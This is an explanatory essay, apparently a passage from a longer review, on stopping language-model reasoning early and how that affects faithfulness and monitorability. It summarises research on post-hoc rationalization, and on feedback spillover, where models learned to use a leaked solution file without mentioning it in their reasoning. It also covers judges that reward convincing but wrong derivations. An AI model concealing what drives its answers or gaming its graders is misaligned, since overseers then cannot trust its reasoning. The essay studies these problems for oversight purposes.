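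The retrained TERMINATOR did far worse in some cases. With Qwen3.5-4B on TruthfulQA, its correct answers scored 73.0 points below full reasoning, averaging about 18. These answers gave the judge almost no supporting reasoning to assess. With Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA-Diamond, however, TERMINATOR scored 2.8 points above full reasoning.

The judge scored only the text before the stop, so some of the loss may be reasoning that continued in the answer. That can't explain the results for gpt-oss-20b, which almost never continued reasoning in its answer and still lost 18.9 points on GPQA-Diamond with DEER. The correct answers with and without early stopping may also come from different questions, and those from early stops probably include more lucky guesses.

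Responses can be flawed even after full reasoning. R1-Qwen3-8B's correct programs averaged only 66.8 when it had finished reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the flaws in responses that scored below 50. With full reasoning, 36.1% had an insufficient derivation and 49.0% contradicted the final answer, compared with 38.8% and 54.4% with DEER. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the shortfall comes from the reasoner, so better timing could not remove it. The similar percentages are weak evidence for this, because they describe only the low-scoring responses. If 5 responses in 100 scored low with full reasoning and 20 in 100 with early stopping, the percentages could still be the same.

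### Why outcome scores miss the loss

An outcome score can't measure this kind of loss, because it depends only on the answer and the number of tokens. In the ages example, with a penalty of 1/5,000 per token, stopping at 512 tokens with the correct answer, 109, scores 0.90. If the reasoner had given 109 at 256 tokens, before writing down Allen's present age, it would have scored 0.95, even though a reader couldn't check that response.

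Outcome training discourages unreliable guesses, because a stop model that accepts them will lose points on other questions, but it doesn't discourage answers that the reasoner reliably gets right without writing down the steps. That may be why the losses are largest on TruthfulQA, where a reasoner can often recall the answer or pick it from a short list.

The same problem affects the training of reasoners. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, point out that training rewards a correct final answer but not an answer that depends on the reasoning. A model can therefore learn *post-hoc rationalization*, in which it settles on an answer and then writes plausible reasoning for it. Their test for this compares the probability *p* of the model's answer when it follows the reasoning with its probability p₀ when the model is told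 not to reason:

necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

Necessity is 0.91 if the answer has a probability of 90% with the reasoning and 10% without it, and 0 if both probabilities are 90%. An operator could apply the same formula to a shortened trace to find out whether the remaining reasoning affects the answer. However, a high value would not show that a person can follow the reasoning, and Liu and colleagues checked the measure on models they had deliberately trained to reason badly.

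A developer could also add a judge's support score to the outcome score. Suppose support, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3 for the early answer in the ages example and 0.9 for the answer at 512 tokens. The later stop then scores higher if the weight on support is above 0.0512 / 0.6, or about 0.09. But the stop model would then learn the judge's mistakes.

Choosing a different label takes less work. A stop model that learns TERMINATOR's original arrival label well should keep one derivation of the answer for the reader. The audit retrained TERMINATOR on a different label, which may partly explain the very low support scores.

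### Reasoning or explanation

How much a reader loses also depends on the role of the missing steps. Datta and colleagues take their forced answers as evidence that a model's answer is often settled early and that the rest of the trace explains it.

For Qwen3-4B, they report as a main average that the answer changed in 32% of queries, but the plain average of the four tasks is 43%. Their other main average, 760 tokens after the last change, is close to the average after smoothing, which ignores a new answer until it has lasted for several sentences. Without smoothing, the average over the four tasks is about 550 tokens. On harder questions, including GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change.

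Later steps could make the reasoner more certain even if they don't change its answer, so Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer. They found that it often jumps to a high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and then stays there. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with very little effect on performance.

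Even the early reasoning steps may sometimes explain a decision the model has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered those states to try to reverse the decision, the model changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Its written reasoning then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

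If the later steps only explain the answer, cutting them removes nothing that produced it. The cut may even help a reader, since a long justification can make a decision look more carefully considered than it was. But someone checking a calculation needs to see the steps, even if the model could have reached the answer without writing them.

The later steps can also be real checks that look useless only in hindsight, because they found no mistake and the answer never changed. Stopping before them takes away a reason for the reader to trust the answer, and on other questions the same kind of check would have corrected a wrong answer.

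*Reasoning Theater* found signs of both kinds of text in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a probe of the hidden states identified the final answer far earlier than a monitor that read the text. On hard GPQA-Diamond questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. Backtracking and sudden insights appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large change. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy.

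Because the probe can detect an answer earlier than the text monitor, a stop model that reads hidden states can stop the reasoner before the text shows where the answer comes from. The answer may be correct and the stop may save a lot of computation, but the reader gets only the start of the argument. A stop model that reads the text has to wait for the steps to appear, unless it solves the question itself.

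### The oversight case for separate training

One argument for keeping the stop model separate is that joint training can make the parts of a system harder to understand. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organization that works on AI for reasoning, contrasts supervising outcomes with supervising process. Under process supervision, developers train each part to perform a role that people understand. Training all the parts together on a final result almost always improves that result, but it also changes what the parts do, until nobody can interpret them individually.

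Ought illustrates this with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. One of its networks looks like a model of how the game changes after each move. Because DeepMind trained all of MuZero's networks together to predict and maximize rewards, that network's internal states need not correspond to anything in the game.

The halter's system follows the opposite principle, with parts that are trained separately. To test further whether its answers depended on its reasoning, Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from logic puzzles, leaving only the rules, so that no valid proof was possible. Their system's accuracy dropped by 48.8 percentage points, to 29.5%, and it usually answered "Unknown". A baseline that wrote a proof and an answer together dropped by only 4.3 points, to 61.2%, because it had hardly been using its proofs.

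The baseline also made up facts in up to 60% of the science problems, compared with at most 1% for the modular system. These results support the design as a whole, which also restricts what each part can read, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from separate training.

Joint training also risks *feedback spillover*, in which feedback on answers changes how the reasoning looks. Suppose a developer penalizes a reasoner whenever its answer mentions using a leaked solution. The reasoner may learn to use the solution without mentioning it in the answer. The reasoning can also stop mentioning it, even though nobody scores the reasoning, for two reasons. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so an update that makes answers sound innocent can do the same to the reasoning. Innocent-sounding reasoning also tends to lead to innocent-sounding answers, so training reinforces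 both.

When training penalized small Qwen models for mentioning in their output the file that contained a solution, they also mentioned it less in their reasoning, although they still took the answer from it.

Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer prevents a habit learned in the answers from spreading to the reasoning through shared weights. A penalty on answers can still affect the reasoning if the reasoning model is rewarded for the answers that follow, so the developer also has to keep that penalty out of the reasoning model's updates. Adding a stop model to a frozen reasoner avoids both problems because the reasoner isn't updated at all.

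### What happens when training shortens the reasoning

Training a model to write less can make its reasoning harder to check, which suggests an advantage to stopping it early without changing its weights. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it includes every step needed for the output) and legibility. After 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480 on GPQA-Diamond, but only from 3.958 to 3.872 on MMLU-Pro.

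*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) likewise reports that compressing reasoning often makes models less trustworthy in ways that standard reasoning benchmarks don't reveal. Its modified version of DPO shortened reasoning by 19.3% with a much smaller loss of trustworthiness.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for the cause. They trained three reasoners with three kinds of length pressure, for a total of 15 settings. To measure faithfulness, they had other language models predict a reasoner's answer to a related question, with and without its reasoning on the original one. If the accuracy of these predictions is *a* with the reasoning and a₀ without it, then

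faithfulness = (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

Reasoning that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. In most cases, the main reason was that the trained reasoner answered less consistently when asked the same question repeatedly, and no explanation could make that inconsistency predictable.

For example, the original Olmo3-7B-Think predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range, and its output listed glucose as the deciding factor. After one kind of training, its output still listed raised glucose as the main risk, but it predicted diabetes for only about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal ones. Its faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

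Length had less effect on faithfulness. One method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, while faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. In a separate test, the trained models' reasoning mostly still mentioned a user's opinion or a misleading hint when it had influenced them, except after very heavy compression.

Short reasoning can therefore remain useful to a reader, and much of the harm comes from changing the reasoner, which favors a separate stop model. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test early stopping, which could also make answers less consistent. Mo and colleagues found that early partial answers often changed with the wording of the cue. Early stopping also removes everything that would have come later in the trace, including any sentence disclosing that the reasoner followed a user's hint. A reasoner trained to be brief can still include that sentence.

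### What a frozen reasoner does not prevent

Freezing the reasoner keeps its writing the same, but the stop model still selects which prefixes become answers. Suppose that full reasoning gets 90% of questions right, and that 15% of the traces that end correctly first pass through a tidy but wrong answer. A stop model that accepts the first tidy answer lowers accuracy to 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, and the user sees tidy but wrong answers more often.

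A stop model trained on an answer key would learn to avoid many of these stops, but one trained on judges' preferences might not. Ought warns that substitute goals often fail to distinguish what seems good from what is good. In the ages example, a judge who overlooks the last step may accept a neatly derived 99 and see no reason to prefer waiting. If judges often make such mistakes, the stop model will learn to stop after a clean derivation, whether or not it answers the question.

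This is an inference, since nobody appears to have trained and tested such a stop model. The closest evidence is the audit's support scores, which averaged 80.5 for Qwen3.5-9B's wrong answers on TruthfulQA with full reasoning and 66.7 for its correct answers with DEER. Someone who trusted the better-supported answer would often choose the wrong one. The audit's judge was asked to rate support, not truth, so it was not necessarily mistaken. But a judge without an answer key may have little besides apparent support to judge by.

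Where an answer key exists, a developer can reduce this risk by using the judge only to choose among stops that give the correct answer. The judge's bias toward convincing text then can't lead it to pick a wrong answer during training. This doesn't work for open-ended tasks, where a developer would most need preferences.

The protection also ends if a developer later trains the reasoner on the stopped traces. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* trained its reasoner to imitate traces that PUMA had shortened. If the stop model had favored convincing prefixes, the reasoner would learn to write more of them, and the judges' mistakes would affect its reasoning. Commercial pressure makes this kind of training likely, and Ought expects strong pressure to tune the parts of most systems for overall results.

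Freezing the reasoner also does not fix any rationalizing it already does. Its developers usually trained it on final answers, so its full traces may contain reasoning that played no part in the answer. Separate training can only keep the stop model from making this worse.

When a user questions an answer from a frozen reasoner, the software can check it by returning to the saved prefix, leaving out the answer and letting the reasoner continue. The new text is a fresh sample, so it may differ from what the reasoner would have written the first time. But it doesn't depend on the answer the user received, so if it reaches a different one, the user has a good reason to doubt the original answer.
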